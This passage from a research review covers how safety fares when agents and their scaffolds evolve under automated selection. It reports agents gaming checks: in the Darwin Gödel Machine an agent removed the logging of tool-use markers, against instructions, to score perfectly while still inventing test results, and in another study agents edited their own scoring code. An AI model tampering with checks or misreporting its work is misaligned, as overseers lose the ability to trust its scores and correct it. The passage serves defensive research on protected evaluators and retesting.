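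When Rosser and Foerster ran the search for capability alone, without the suggestions, safety barely changed. Shao and colleagues' workflow search also selected only for performance, but it sharply reduced refusals. The side effects of selecting for performance evidently vary a lot between systems.

In a third version, Rosser and Foerster rewarded harmful answers along with performance on DROP. After ten generations, the most vulnerable scaffold gave unsafe answers to 81.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 76.8% for the worst hand-written one. Its capability score was 67.7, well within the range for hand-written scaffolds, so a capability test would not have singled it out. They suggest that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model's safety than to strengthen it. The evidence for this is weak. The 4.8-point gap is no larger than the margin of error on either figure, and the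 most capable scaffold in the same run was also the safest, with 26.0% unsafe answers. Also, one hand-written scaffold was rated safe on 18% of requests in the first experiment and about 54% in this one, a difference far too big for the stated margins of error to explain.

### Gains on tests outside the score

The best evidence that safety gained through selection carries over to other tests comes from *SHE*, by Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026). They evolved an agent's *harness*, the text and rules that surround its model. The harness's four editable parts were a system prompt, a bank of safety rules, a memory of past failures and a policy on tool use. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the agent's failures and proposed small edits. The program accepted an edit only if the safety score rose and the task score didn't fall, so unlike Pareto selection, it couldn't trade safety for performance.

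The search used 15 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, each in one ordinary version and five versions under attack. On the other 185 tasks in the experiment, the attack success rate fell from 8.6% to 5.5%, while the agent's task success rate under attack rose from 33.5% to 47.6%. Qu and colleagues then tested the harness on AgentHarm, which the search had not used and which had a different judge. The harm score fell from 19.8% to 9.8%, and refusals of harmful requests rose from 78.4% to 86.4%.

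The hand-written starting harness provided most of the protection. It cut the harm score by 32 points from 51.9%, the score with no defence, and the search removed another 10. Still, the search improved safety instructions that it was free to rewrite. The best version came from round 17 of 20, and restoring the original version of any one of its four parts made attacks more successful. This experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing whether written safeguards survive repeated editing. But it provides little evidence about the error rate u in ordinary revisions, because the editing model was told to improve safety and the program discarded edits that didn't.

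Some other searches use a safety score without showing that the result carries over. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) describes SOS, a 2024 method that alternates between improving a prompt's performance and its safety. *MAGE* (2026) applies Pareto selection to accuracy, prompt length and safety. Three candidates per round differed too little in accuracy for selection to have much effect, but five were enough.

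Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MOAE*, ran a new search for every request. Their program tried seven versions of an agent's working instructions and scored each on the task, the quality of the steps and safety. On a travel-planning benchmark, choosing the version that best balanced the three scores improved all of them for all three models tested. With the model Gemma 4, choosing for safety alone cut the risk score from 0.304 to 0.063 but also lowered the task score from 0.748 to 0.650. Only 13.9% of requests produced a version that beat the original on all three scores.

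On AgentDojo, Jiang and colleagues reduced attack success against Qwen3 from 9.4% to zero. They ran the search again for each of the 64 cases with the safety score available, so the experiment tests the search procedure and doesn't show that instructions selected on some cases would protect an agent on others.

Rewarding safety has worked less well when the model's weights change. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, adding a safety reward to self-training only partly prevented the loss of refusals, and it slowed the gains in capability. It worked better to identify a small set of internal features that produce refusals, under 2% of the total, and penalise training for changing them. Refusal rates stayed above 95% on harmful requests that had not been used to find the features, and capability rose about as much as without the penalty. The remaining problem was over-refusal. For one small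 model, the paper reports only that it affected fewer than 18% of ordinary requests, which could still be high.

### A perfect score from a disabled check

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a lineage gaming a score meant to improve its behaviour. The system starts with a single coding agent, which edits its own code to produce a descendant. Every descendant that can still edit code joins an archive, from which the program picks parents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. In the main experiment, 80 rounds raised success on a set of software bugs from 20% to 50%, while the underlying model stayed the same.

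A separate experiment selected agents for honesty about tool use. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a long history to read, it sometimes wrote out the result of a software test it had never run. An agent could earn up to 2 points per task, one for not inventing tool results and another for also using real tools in every call. Its final score was the average over three tasks. The scoring program detected invented results using markers that the agent's code recorded whenever a tool ran.

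After 150 rounds, one lineage had made real progress, reaching a score of 1.67 by keeping better records of tool use and adding ways to remove invented results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the logging of the markers, despite explicit instructions to leave them alone. The check could then no longer detect invented results, although the agent still produced them.

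If parents were chosen in proportion to their scores, and both agents had the same number of offspring, the gamed agent would be picked about 20% more often than the honest one. Selecting for a safety score can therefore spread the behaviour the score is meant to remove. Cheating also took fewer steps here, since disabling a check took two changes and the honest lineage had still not reached a full score.

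Zhang, Hu and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification. They report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible, but give no rates. Hiding the code didn't eliminate gaming, because the check depended on records produced by code that the agents could edit. A reliable check therefore requires operators to protect those records as well as the checking code.

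### Putting the check out of reach

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured what happens when agents can't change the code that scores them. They asked agents to improve a test result on three machine-learning tasks. The agents ran on TinyLlama and an early Qwen model, both small and old. When the scoring code was in the agents' own workspace, they modified it in half the runs, and the reported results were often higher than the true ones. When Atinafu and Cohen computed the result with a clean copy of the code outside the workspace, the agents attempted changes just as often, but none affected the score.

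The figure of exactly one half may reflect the set-up, because there were equal numbers of two kinds of agent and one kind could account for all the attempts. Atinafu and Cohen also counted any edit to the scoring script as an attempt, whatever its purpose. There is stronger evidence that the protection works, since it also stopped scripted attacks that altered the score every time without it. It added 25% to 31% to the typical running time.

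Moving the scoring code didn't stop a scripted attacker from reading the test answers during training. The attacker succeeded in every run until Atinafu and Cohen blocked access to those files too. These were all single runs in which no agent passed anything on to a successor, so the benefit for a lineage is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because agents that can't alter their scores can't gain a selective advantage by tampering with them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest a stronger version for self-improving agents, an unmodifiable component that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it, but they didn't test one.

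An agent can still learn to satisfy a check it can't edit, as AgentBreeder's refusing scaffolds did. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues theoretically that searching over more candidates doesn't overcome an evaluator's limits if the candidates can adapt to it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) therefore lets the evaluators evolve as well, and promotes a new evaluator only after a comparison with known correct answers that no evaluator controls. The evolving agents and evaluators must then be unable to alter that comparison.

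### When an old pass no longer counts

An agent can also become unsafe without changing, if its circumstances change after it passes a test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had language models repeatedly revise small programs, often to make them cheaper to run. Each program had to check that a user had permission before it acted. Some saved money by storing the result of an earlier check and checking again only if the user's access token had changed. Programs with this shortcut passed every test. The researchers then introduced a new rule under which permission could be withdrawn at a higher level without changing the token. The original program, which checked every time, was still correct, but many of the cheaper ones acted without permission.

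The experiment consisted of 48 runs built from parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code. When selection relied on scores from before the change, 22 runs ended with an unsafe program in use, even though each of their archives contained a correct one. Retesting the archive and updating the scores reduced that number to zero. On separately written tests that had no influence on selection, 3 of the 48 programs selected with updated scores were unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores.

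Experiments therefore directly support scoring safety at every generation, at least for rules with a clear right answer. Testing the program that is about to run matters most. In a related set of 72 runs, retesting only the parents of new versions left 22 unsafe programs in use, while retesting programs before use left none that were unsafe on the original tests. It is unknown whether the same routine would protect refusals, because judges of harmful answers make many more mistakes than a test of whether a user had permission.

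Starting the full tests late was much less effective. In tasks about user consent, Zhang, Wang and colleagues began full testing in the fourth generation, after some lineages had already become unsafe. When the editing model revised the previous version each time, only 33.3% of lineages were safe at the end. The tests detected the failures, but if the current program and both proposed replacements failed, the system kept running the current one. When the editing model revised the original program each time instead, 90.3% of lineages ended safe.

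In the meantime, the system can fall back to an earlier program that passes the current tests, or stop until a program passes. This fallback is a practical form of the restoration rate v in the selection model, since the operator puts back a safeguard that the lineage has lost. All lineages with this fallback or with full testing from the start ended with correct programs, which cost on average over 43% less to run than the original. These savings exclude the cost of testing, which can exceed them if a program is used only briefly.

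The separately written tests were never used to select which programs survived. If a developer starts rejecting agents for failing such tests, the tests become part of the score and agents can adapt to them too. Keeping some tests in reserve and replacing them from time to time seems sensible, but none of these experiments compared lineages with and without reserved tests.
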